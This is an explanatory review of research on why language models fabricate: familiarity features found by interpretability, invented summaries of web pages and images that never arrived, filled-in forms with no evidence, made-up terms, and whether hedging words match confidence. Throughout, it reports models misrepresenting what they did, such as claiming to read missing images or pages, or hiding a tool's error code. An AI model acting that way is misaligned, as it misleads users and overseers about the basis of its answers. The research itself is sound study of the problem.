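A model that abstains only on unfamiliar questions must have some internal signal of what is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns called "features" that often correspond to something a person can name. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

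In all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, for instance, a known-name feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and an unknown-name feature responded to the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers then amplified these features, a technique called steering. With the unknown-name feature amplified, Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and one about a well-known basketball player. Amplifying the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss before. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The features came from the pretrained model but also affected refusals in the chat version, which suggests that post-training connected an existing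 signal to a new response.

Ferrando and colleagues also found an effect on how the model retrieves facts. Some of its components, called attention heads, collect information from the name and carry it to the point where the model writes its answer. These heads drew less on unknown names than on known ones, and amplifying the unknown-name feature made them draw less on known names too. With less information about the individual, the answer might depend more on the type of question, but the researchers did not test this.

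*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. Outside the chat format, the model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologized and did not name one.

In the chat, the request for a sport activated features that favored naming one, but "can't answer" features outweighed them. The chat format seems to activate the "can't answer" features for any question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For a known name such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress them, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers amplified the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they inhibited the same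 features for Jordan, it sometimes gave words like "Hypothetical". In a plain-language summary, Anthropic described Claude's default of declining as counterintuitive.

These experiments probably capture only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features much more than they vary naturally to get interesting effects, and amplifying the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among its successes.

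### A familiar name with unknown details

If recognizing a name suppresses the "can't answer" response, a model may fabricate when it recognizes a person but lacks the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without intervention when asked for a paper by the less famous Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study.

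Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the gap between recognizing a name and knowing the facts. He asked four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, to say in one sentence who each of 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes was. Even in the smallest model, a measure of internal activity distinguished famous from invented names almost perfectly. Accuracy was very different, with an athlete counted as correct only if all five sampled answers were judged correct.

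| Model size (parameters) | Famous athletes correct, strict judging | Famous athletes correct, lenient judging |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict counts are somewhat too low because the judge sometimes failed answers that the length limit had cut off. In most of their failures, the small models identified the athlete correctly but added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. No internal measure reliably separated right from wrong answers about the famous athletes.

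The Bielik models also rarely refused or hedged. Their 2,520 answers about all three groups of athletes included two refusals and one hedged answer. A model can therefore have an internal signal of recognition that doesn't affect whether it abstains. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that abstaining on the basis of familiarity would withhold more answers about little-known subjects.

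A model can also give a famous name in place of a rare one that resembles it. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes a prompt whose correct answer was Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist. As the model processed the prompt, associations with the much more famous Elon Musk grew stronger, and it gave Musk's name. Musk is the typical answer for a technology entrepreneur called Elon, although the prompt's details fit Ganor.

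A model can make such errors even when it has the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. For example, saying that a physicist did *not* formulate special relativity rules out Einstein, but the mention of relativity may still lead a model to choose him. Across 2,925 questions and eight setups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models had to reply with only a name. Many errors occurred even though the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

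Rephrasing a question can help tell the two causes apart, because a model that answers correctly under another phrasing had the fact. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for errors that persist however one changes the prompt, and attributes them to absent or inaccessible memory.

### Invented particulars and generic answers

When asked about a paper on screens and sleep, a model might write, "The researchers surveyed 412 students at three schools," or "The study explores how screen habits relate to sleep and discusses what this means for families." Both answers are based on what similar papers contain. The second is usually true because it describes what nearly all such papers have in common, whereas an invented detail such as 412 students is one of many possible values and is usually false.

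Which of these a model gives depends largely on the form of the question. A model asked for a year can only give a particular year, a range or an abstention, while a model asked for a summary can write sentences that would fit any paper. Instructions about length also matter. Lu and colleagues asked questions about invented subjects with three different instructions and measured how often each model committed to a specific answer.

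| Model | "Answer with a single short phrase" | No instruction | Reply "I don't know" if you don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

All four models invented answers most often when asked for a short phrase, which leaves little room to explain what they don't know. The researchers counted any reply without a specific value as a refusal, so these figures don't separate generic replies from admissions of ignorance.

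Models also differ on the same task. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether models recognize people's names. Some models often answered "unknown", while others always produced a confident biography.

Training on detailed examples encourages a model to invent details. In Kang and colleagues' experiment with plot summaries, the model trained only on examples gave about as much detail for unfamiliar titles as for familiar ones. It described *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, as the story of a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model described it as a series of short films featuring puppets.

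The scoring rule explains much of this difference. A true fact scored 2 points and a false one lost 3, so a claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. If "surveyed 412 students" has a 0.1% chance of being true and "collected data about adolescents" has a 95% chance, the exact claim loses about 3 points on average and the vague one gains 1.75. The rule discourages invented details but not generic answers, because a true generic claim scores as much as a true informative one.

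There is little direct evidence about when models give generic answers. Kang and colleagues counted true and false facts but did not check how many other films each summary would fit. The mention of puppets suggests that their model had learned something about *Sam and Friends*, which would make its response a broader answer with some support.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of their own behavior with predictions based only on the average behavior of a group of models, which can detect generic answers. After fine-tuning, one set of self-descriptions became more accurate, but the average-based predictions also improved because fine-tuning had made the model's behavior more typical. The researchers therefore credited self-description only with the improvement beyond that of the average-based predictions. For summaries of unseen papers, the equivalent test would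 be whether a summary fits its own paper better than it fits others with similar titles.

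## Questions about files never received and things that do not exist

It can be hard to show that a model has fabricated a detail about a real paper, because the model may have learned some of the paper's contents in pretraining. Researchers avoid this by asking about a file they never sent or a thing they made up. If a model reports a finding from an X-ray it never received, the finding is fabricated even if it happens to be true, so researchers can recognize the fabrication without knowing the correct answer.

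The test works best when the prompt contains no clues about the missing content. In practice, questions often contain some, and a model can use them to build a convincing answer.

### Summaries written from a web address

Before ChatGPT could open web pages, many users believed it could, because they pasted in an address and got back a plausible summary. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*, tested this with four made-up addresses in the style of the news site Ars Technica.

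The first two addresses described the singer Taylor Swift as secretly a panda and as the discoverer of a new breed of panda. ChatGPT called these articles fictional and declined to summarize them. The third address described Swift arguing for science education in March 2023, and ChatGPT declined because it took that date to be in the future. When Willison changed the year to 2021, ChatGPT summarized the article in detail, including a tweet Swift had supposedly written for a conference of science teachers.

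ChatGPT invented the summary using only the words and the date in the address. Its refusals made the summary more believable, because someone who sees a chatbot reject a fake address may conclude that it tried to open the page. Willison himself briefly wondered whether ChatGPT had gained web access.

GPT-4, then new, was inconsistent. It declined to list the processors on a Microsoft page, explaining that it could not access live websites, but it summarized the nonexistent Swift article and described it as an opinion piece by Swift.

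ChatGPT gained a browsing tool soon afterward, but the problem continued. *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* (Willison, 2024) describes a case in which an editor at The Verge gave ChatGPT the address of an article he had written. The Verge's website blocked ChatGPT's browsing tool, and ChatGPT invented a summary instead of reporting that it could not open the page.

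### Images that never arrived

OpenAI ran a similar test with images for its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety. It removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and measured how often the answers were deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented what the model had done or how it had reasoned. The rate was 87% for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and 9% for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers.

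OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking for this situation by giving it partly or entirely impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were requests from which OpenAI had removed important content, such as a question about an unavailable image. The test therefore closely resembled the training. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader collection of questions that a model should decline, where gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions that called for it, compared with 44% for o3.

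In *Mirage*, researchers at Stanford University (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found high rates of fabrication in several companies' models, including GPT-5. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from brain scans to license plates, and sent them without images or further instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The researchers call an answer that did neither a "mirage".

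The models they tested, which also included Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave such answers more than 60% of the time on average. The details varied by model. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. Asked to name an object in the sky, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon. Gemini 3 Pro reported a count of 98 people in a nonexistent crowd.

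Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, telling it in the prompt that one image was attached. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common overall, including heart attacks and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. This bias toward disease may be another case of a model defaulting to a typical answer, since medical texts mostly discuss images that show something wrong, but the study did not test that explanation.

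Small changes in wording made fabrication more common. When the researchers added a standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most of the models gave mirage answers 90–100% of the time. A developer might add this instruction to improve accuracy, and it does help when there is an image. Stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. The companies' own chat apps noticed missing images more often than the same models did when other software called them directly, but the apps did about as badly when the message included that statement.

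The two tests used different questions, settings and scoring, so the GPT-5 results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's 9%. OpenAI looked for deceptive answers, while Asadi and colleagues counted every answer that neither mentioned the missing image nor sounded unsure, which could include general advice on reading an X-ray. Neither study shows how much each difference contributed to the gap. A low rate of deceptive answers about missing charts is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice a missing X-ray.

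### Telling the model that the image is missing

Models can often answer multiple-choice questions about images they never received. Asadi and colleagues ran standard tests of image understanding with and without the images. The table shows GPT-5.1's results on three of these tests.

| Test | Random guessing | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 48% | 76% |
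| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | about 20% | 44% | 66% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | about 20% | 44% | 62% |

Across four models and six tests, accuracy without images averaged 70–80% of accuracy with them. This ratio exaggerates what the models achieved on some tests. One test consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would be right half the time, which is two-thirds of the accuracy of a model that was right 75% of the time. The results in the table are still well above chance. They do not measure honesty, because the instructions required the model to choose an answer.

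The researchers then told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

This is surprising, because the notice took no information away from the model. Asadi and colleagues suggest that when a model is told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the text of the question. Without the notice, they think, it behaves as if the image were there and picks up on subtler patterns in how the test's writers phrase questions and answers.

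Another possibility is that the model had seen some of the questions in training and the notice made the prompt look less familiar. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose when the researchers merely named the test in the instructions, which supports this explanation. The two explanations are compatible. The researchers did not examine the model's internal activity, and they acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference.

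A model that assumes it has an image answers somewhat more accurately than one that says it is guessing, but it gives a false account of where its answer came from. The higher accuracy therefore does not mean that users are better off. A doctor who knew that the scan had failed to upload would not want either answer.

Correct answers are also poor evidence that a model used the image. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with three billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same collection, it outperformed leading models that were given the images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its written explanations sometimes looked just like real readings of an X-ray. To find out whether a model relies on an image, a tester has to remove the image and check whether the answers change.

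### Forms with no space for "unknown"

The format of an answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. Businesses often have a model fill in a form instead of writing prose, so that another program can process the result. The form might require one word from a fixed list to describe a customer's mood.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models the same inputs and questions and changed only the format of the answer. In the main test, each input was a social media post with counts of its likes and replies but none of the replies' text. One post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies. The models had to describe how people were reacting, in one of three formats:

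- a few sentences of prose
- a form that accepted "insufficient evidence" or a blank in every field
- a form that required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes, and a representative reaction, with no option for missing evidence

Usman counted any specific claim about people's reactions as a fabrication.

| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
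| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 fabricated a reaction in one of 40 prose answers and in all 40 forms with required fields. The model had the same information each time, so missing knowledge cannot explain the difference. It could write in prose that there were no replies to analyze, and it could choose "insufficient evidence" in the second form.

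The Claude models differed widely. Haiku refused to fill in the required form in all 40 trials and explained why in prose. Opus refused in 39 of 53. These refusals are honest, but a program that expects a completed form would treat them as errors. Sonnet fabricated almost every time in all three formats, as did several of the open models, whose parameters anyone can download, so requiring the form could not make these models fabricate much more often.

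The open models also rarely declined to answer when the form let them. Usman tested five of them with software that blocks any text that doesn't fit the form but accepts "insufficient evidence" or a blank. In 200 trials, the models never used either option for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, and did so only 12 times for a less important field, which asked how controversial the post was. Adding an "unknown" option is an easy fix for a model like GPT-5.5, but developers need to check that their own model will choose it.

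An explicit instruction did not reliably prevent fabrication either. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. When the fields were required, this stopped the fabrication in one open model, Phi-4, but had no effect on four others, including GPT-5.5. The sixth, Opus, rarely fabricated even without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials with the instruction, so these results are less certain than those in the table.

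A second set of inputs consisted of 20 customer support tickets that gave details such as the ticket's priority and the number of earlier contacts, but not what the customer had said, because nobody had transcribed the call. When all the fields of the form were required, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials and complaints in three, but it never invented a quotation, writing instead that none was available. Usman attributes the difference to free-text fields having room for a disclaimer, unlike fixed lists.

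The Claude models fabricated nothing about these tickets in any format. When asked to fill in the required form, Haiku and Sonnet declined in prose every time. Opus replied with a small form of its own that reported insufficient data and gave a reason. A program can read this kind of refusal, so it may be the most practical response to a form that nobody could fill in honestly. Usman suggests that Sonnet was more careful with the tickets than with the posts because attributing words to a particular customer seems more clearly wrong than describing the mood of a crowd. The study cannot confirm this because the tickets also differed from the posts in other ways.

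Usman also ran controls to check whether the careful models were reluctant to answer in general. With a transcript in the ticket, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly in all 20 trials, so their refusals on the other tickets were a response to the missing evidence.

This is a small study by one researcher, with artificial inputs, two subjects and only English text. He reached the commercial models through the companies' coding tools, which may add their own instructions. A model judge scored the prose answers, though simple code scored the forms. Chance is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's results, because the 95% confidence intervals are 0–13% for prose and 91–100% for required fields.

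A more serious objection is that the inputs contained some evidence. Thousands of likes suggest that some people approve of a post, and a customer who has made contact three times about a high-priority problem may well be frustrated. When GPT-5.5 chose "frustrated" from a list, it made a reasonable guess, but the form gave it no way to mark the answer as one. Listing three themes from unseen replies is a much clearer fabrication. But a business that stores both answers in a database has the same problem with each, because nobody reading the entries later can tell that they were guesses.

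### Asking about things that do not exist

A question about a made-up thing can ask directly whether it exists or take its existence for granted. Jung and Gonen (2026) compared the two kinds of question in *PHANTOMBENCH*, using 62,411 invented terms and names. They made these by recombining parts of real ones. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and parts of conference names became "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only inventions with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

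Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered the full set, and every answer that did not abstain was counted as a fabrication. The fabrication rate was 16.2% when the models were asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when they were asked what it meant. The gap was wider for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a commercial model from Google. On about 1,000 invented terms, it fabricated 6% of the time when asked whether the term existed and 42% when asked what it meant.

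A question about a term's meaning presupposes that there is something to explain, and Jung and Gonen conclude that this encourages fabrication. But a question about when a term originated presupposes the term's existence just as much, and Gemini 3.6 Flash fabricated answers to those questions only 14% of the time. The researchers suggest that a question about meaning also allows a wider range of plausible answers.

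The design of the test may contribute too, because some of the invented terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis", make sense. Anyone who knows that levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin could explain what the phrase would mean. Jung and Gonen treat any information about an invented term as a hallucination, but an explanation of its parts has some basis, unlike a date of origin. Some of the 33.4% may therefore be reasonable interpretations that the models failed to label as such.

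The six models fabricated at very different rates. Averaged over all the questions, Llama 3.1 8B fabricated 7.3% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%. Larger models did not always fabricate less. In the Qwen 3 family, fabrication mostly declined up to the 14-billion-parameter model, then rose again in the 32-billion-parameter model.

A model could also get a low rate by abstaining on everything, so Jung and Gonen asked about common real concepts too. Most models abstained much more often on the invented concepts. But the three open models that abstained most on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so part of their success may reflect a general reluctance to answer.

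The models treated rare real concepts much like invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, abstention rates for invented and rare concepts correlated at 0.78, compared with 0.31 for invented and common concepts. The models also worded their abstentions similarly for rare and invented concepts. This suggests that they respond mainly to how unfamiliar a name is, which would not show whether the thing exists. If so, a model without a search tool has better grounds for answering "I don't recognize this term" than "this term does not exist".

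An answer that abstains can still contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read 64 such answers by hand and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Eleven of these included something false or nonexistent. Users may be especially inclined to trust claims that follow an admission of ignorance.

Some models also described something else without saying so. For example, a model asked about the invented "deathinducing excitation" might describe the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins. The description may be accurate, but the user could easily miss the switch and conclude that the invented term is real.

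### Details that a long document does not contain

People also ask about things that are missing from a document the model did receive. For example, a user may ask about the deposit in a lease that doesn't mention one, or ask for the name of a manager whom a report never names. The model has to recognize that the document gives no answer.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how well models do this. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, created a database of fictional facts and generated documents from it, so the correct answers and the gaps were known in advance. Some test questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, and others were about a detail missing from one document. The fabrication rate combines both kinds of question.

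The study tested 35 open models on texts of three lengths, measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. The longest was 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 English words. The table shows the lowest fabrication rates for four of the models across four randomness settings.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
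| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated an answer about 10% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested. Only 11 models could handle a text that long, and GLM 4.5, the best at the shorter lengths, was not among them. Roig did not test commercial models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The 10% figure is therefore the minimum for a small group of open models from late 2025, not for all models.

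A model can be good at finding facts in documents but poor at recognizing when they are missing. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air each correctly answered about nine in ten questions whose answers were in the documents. When the answers were not there, Llama fabricated one for half of the questions, while GLM 4.5 Air did so for only 3.4%. A test limited to answerable questions would give the two models similar scores.

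Fabrication often gets worse as texts get longer, perhaps because a model has to rule out every passage to establish that a fact is absent, but needs to find only one to answer a question about a fact that is present. A longer text also contains more near matches that could pass for an answer. In GLM 4.6, though, the ability to find facts also declined at 200,000 tokens, so some of its fabrications probably reflect a general breakdown at that length.

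### What search and file tools change

A search tool can give a model evidence that something does not exist, which the model lacks on its own. Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude often search the web before they answer, and that this helped them abstain when asked about invented terms, probably because the search found nothing. They observed this informally and did not measure the effect. They also point out that a search for a rare term may return a few pages that the model misinterprets, and that hospitals and security agencies may not allow web searches.

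Tools can also fail, as the browsing tool did with The Verge's article. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI deliberately disabled its models' browsing tools or made them return error codes. In these tests, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. An error code is evidence that the page never arrived, so o3's rate shows that a model can have this evidence and still not tell the user.

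A failed upload may leave the model no evidence that the file is missing. The software around the model might drop an image but still label the message as having one attachment. Lines like this made fabrication more common in Asadi and colleagues' experiments. Developers can prevent much of this without changing the model. Their software can check that a file contains readable text or an image and insert a clear error message if it does not.

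Microsoft's Bing chatbot did something similar in 2023, when Willison gave it the address of the nonexistent Swift article. The chatbot said the article was not available, searched for the words in the address and summarized what it found about Swift and science education. The user could tell that the information came from other sources.

For images, a system can also compare the model's answer with the one it gives when the image is withheld. If the two are much the same, the image probably had little influence. Asadi and colleagues report that a system with this kind of check eliminated mirage answers from the output of a group of models for heart images without making their diagnoses less accurate. The individual models still gave such answers, but the system caught them before they reached the user. The check requires extra runs of the model for each question.

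AI companies still test how models handle missing inputs. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set requires tools the model lacks, such as a way to read files or run code. The other refers to missing attachments or contains unfilled placeholders. Users often make both kinds of mistake.

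OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test with a broken search tool but none with missing images. The card's vision section covers a different problem, whether the model responds safely to prohibited requests that combine text and images.

The fabrication rates above all come from models older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. They are a poor guide to how often these newer models invent missing content, because OpenAI's fabrication rate for missing charts fell from 87% to 9% between one reasoning model and its successor.

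## Do "likely" and "might" match the model's confidence?

A model can mark an answer as a guess by adding "likely" or "might". These words help the reader only if the model uses them when it is unsure and leaves them out when it is sure. Researchers test this by scoring the model's confidence and how confident its wording sounds, then comparing the two scores.

### Turning confidence and wording into numbers

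One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times. The software that runs a model usually picks each word partly at random, so the answers can differ. A model that has learned a birth date well tends to repeat it, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, sampled 20 extra answers to each question. They defined the model's confidence in a claim A as the share of those answers that do not contradict it:

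conf(A) = 1 − (sampled answers that contradict A) / (all sampled answers)

Two answers can differ in detail without contradicting each other. For example, "1961" and "August 4, 1961" agree about when Barack Obama was born.

The number for the wording, called decisiveness or dec(A), is the probability a reader would give the claim from the model's wording alone. "He was born in 1961" has a decisiveness near 1, and "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" has a much lower one. Yona and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra as the judge to assign these numbers, and its scores broadly agreed with a survey of how people interpret probability phrases.

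For an answer with n atomic claims, the faithfulness score is

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |dec(Aᵢ) − conf(Aᵢ)|

The score is 1 if the wording of every claim matches the model's confidence in it. Hedging too much or too little lowers the score.

Suppose a model writes, "Harold Penwick was a librarian, probably born in 1893," and a researcher samples ten more answers. All ten agree that he was a librarian, so the confidence in that claim is 1. They disagree about his birth:

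| Birth date given | Sampled answers | Contradicts 1893? |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 4 | No |
| The early 1890s | 2 | No |
| 1888 | 2 | Yes |
| 1897 | 1 | Yes |
| 1901 | 1 | Yes |

Four of the ten contradict the claim, so the model's confidence in 1893 is 0.6. If readers take "probably" to mean about 0.7, the gap is 0.1. The model states the librarian claim without hedging, which matches its confidence of 1, so that gap is 0. The score is 1 minus the average gap, or 1 − (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.95.

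Without "probably", the gap for the birth year would be 0.4 and the score would fall to 0.80. The same mistake would barely lower the score of a long answer. If the answer had 19 other claims, all worded appropriately, the score would be 1 − 0.4/20 = 0.98.

### How a model can be faithful but badly calibrated

This calculation doesn't use Penwick's true birth year, because faithful uncertainty only requires a model's words to match its own confidence. Calibration is how well the model's stated confidence matches the facts.

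Yona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels. Suppose it is asked about the Moon landings 20 times and says every time that they were staged. Its confidence is 1, so a flat statement is faithful. A calibrated model would have to express strong doubt, because claims like this one are almost always false, but that doubt would misrepresent the model's confidence.

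A model can also be calibrated without being faithful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer, which makes it perfectly calibrated. Suppose that, when asked repeatedly, this model always gives the same answer to half of the questions and keeps changing its answer to the others. "I'm 60% sure" then understates its confidence in the first half and probably overstates it in the second, and the user can't tell which answers to check.

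### What the tests found

In the 2024 study, Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on two sets of factual questions. Their metric, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), sorts the answers into ten bands by confidence and gives each band equal weight. A simple average of the faithfulness scores would favor a model that was confident about most questions, since flat statements would then usually be appropriate. A model that always sounds certain gets a cMFG of about 0.5. The metric leaves out answers in which the model declines, so a model gets no credit for an honest "I don't know".

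With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. They never hedged, even when their sampled answers disagreed. In one example, a model stated that Harold Pinter wrote the film *The Dress* and gave no sign that it had another candidate. When the prompt included an instruction to hedge and some examples, the model answered that the writer was "probably Alex van Warmerdam".

Instructions to hedge raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about mostly obscure subjects, but 18 of the 20 results with them stayed below 0.60. The models hedged some answers they gave consistently and did not hedge others despite low confidence.

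The 2026 paper describes a cMFG score of 0.5 as that of a model whose wording has nothing to do with its confidence. This is true of a model that always sounds certain, but a model that called every answer a fifty-fifty guess would score 0.75. The gap between its wording and its confidence would range from 0.05 in the middle confidence bands to 0.45 in the highest and lowest, with an average of 0.25. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 may therefore show only that a model hedges more, not that it hedges the answers it is less sure of. The 2024 results fit this reading, because decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated even in two of the best-scoring cases.

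*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including science, mathematics and common-sense questions. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of five simple prompts for each dataset.

The researchers then tried longer instructions written by other language models. The most effective kind described the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging phrases. It raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 over no instruction and left accuracy largely unchanged. In 83% of comparisons, human raters preferred the resulting answers to those produced by a simple instruction to hedge.

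Much of the improvement may have come from the example phrases. When the researchers removed the description of self-awareness but kept the phrases, four models still showed half to three-quarters of the improvement over the simple instruction. The best score in that comparison was 0.75, the same as for constant fifty-fifty hedging, so the scores alone can't show how much better the models became at choosing which answers to hedge.

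Liu and colleagues also found that faithfulness and calibration were only weakly related across datasets in most models. In tests of four models, Fact-and-Reflection, a prompting method meant to improve calibration, lowered faithfulness, as measured by cMFG, from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29.

### Readers disagree about the same phrase

The decisiveness score gives each phrase a single number, but people read the same phrase differently. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had five crowdworkers rate each of 10,000 hedged answers from 0 to 100. Language models had written the answers to convey five levels of confidence.

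The researchers then identified raters who had followed the instructions carefully. At each level, they kept only the ratings within one standard deviation of these raters' average. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, or about a quarter. If everyone's ratings had followed the same bell curve as the careful raters', about two-thirds would have remained.

Some of the discarded ratings were clearly mistakes, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer. Others may have been honest readings that differed from the average, or reasonable ratings of a phrase that was stronger or weaker than its intended level. Because the filter doesn't distinguish between these cases, the final set of 1,622 answers, each with at least three remaining ratings, makes readers' ratings look more consistent than they were.

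Tao and colleagues also object that the 2024 study checked its judge against only 18 phrases. When they ran that study's scoring method with GPT-5 on their own set, its typical error was about 17 points out of 100, even after they removed the most unusual human ratings. A small model they trained on human ratings had a typical error of about 7 points.

A later study, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), asked native speakers of seven languages to mark the lowest and highest confidence that an expression could convey, instead of giving a single number. The average range was 22 to 29 points wide, depending on the language, and some people's ranges for the same expression did not overlap. In the Penwick example, the 10-point gap between "probably" and the model's confidence is smaller than a single reader's uncertainty about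 what such a word means.

Ratings also varied by language. Italian and Hindi speakers assigned more confidence to weak expressions than most other groups did, while Japanese speakers assigned less to strong ones. Each language had only seven to ten raters and its own set of expressions, so some differences may come from the expressions themselves. Still, a scale based on English speakers' ratings may not work for a model that answers in Japanese.

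### Whether models have a scale of their own

If people can't agree on what "likely" means, it may be unfair to expect a model to use the word as the average reader would. Using "perhaps" whenever confidence is around 0.8 would be odd, but if a model did so consistently, users or software could learn to interpret it.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such private scales in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained a given phrase, then tested how well this average predicted its confidence when it used the phrase again.

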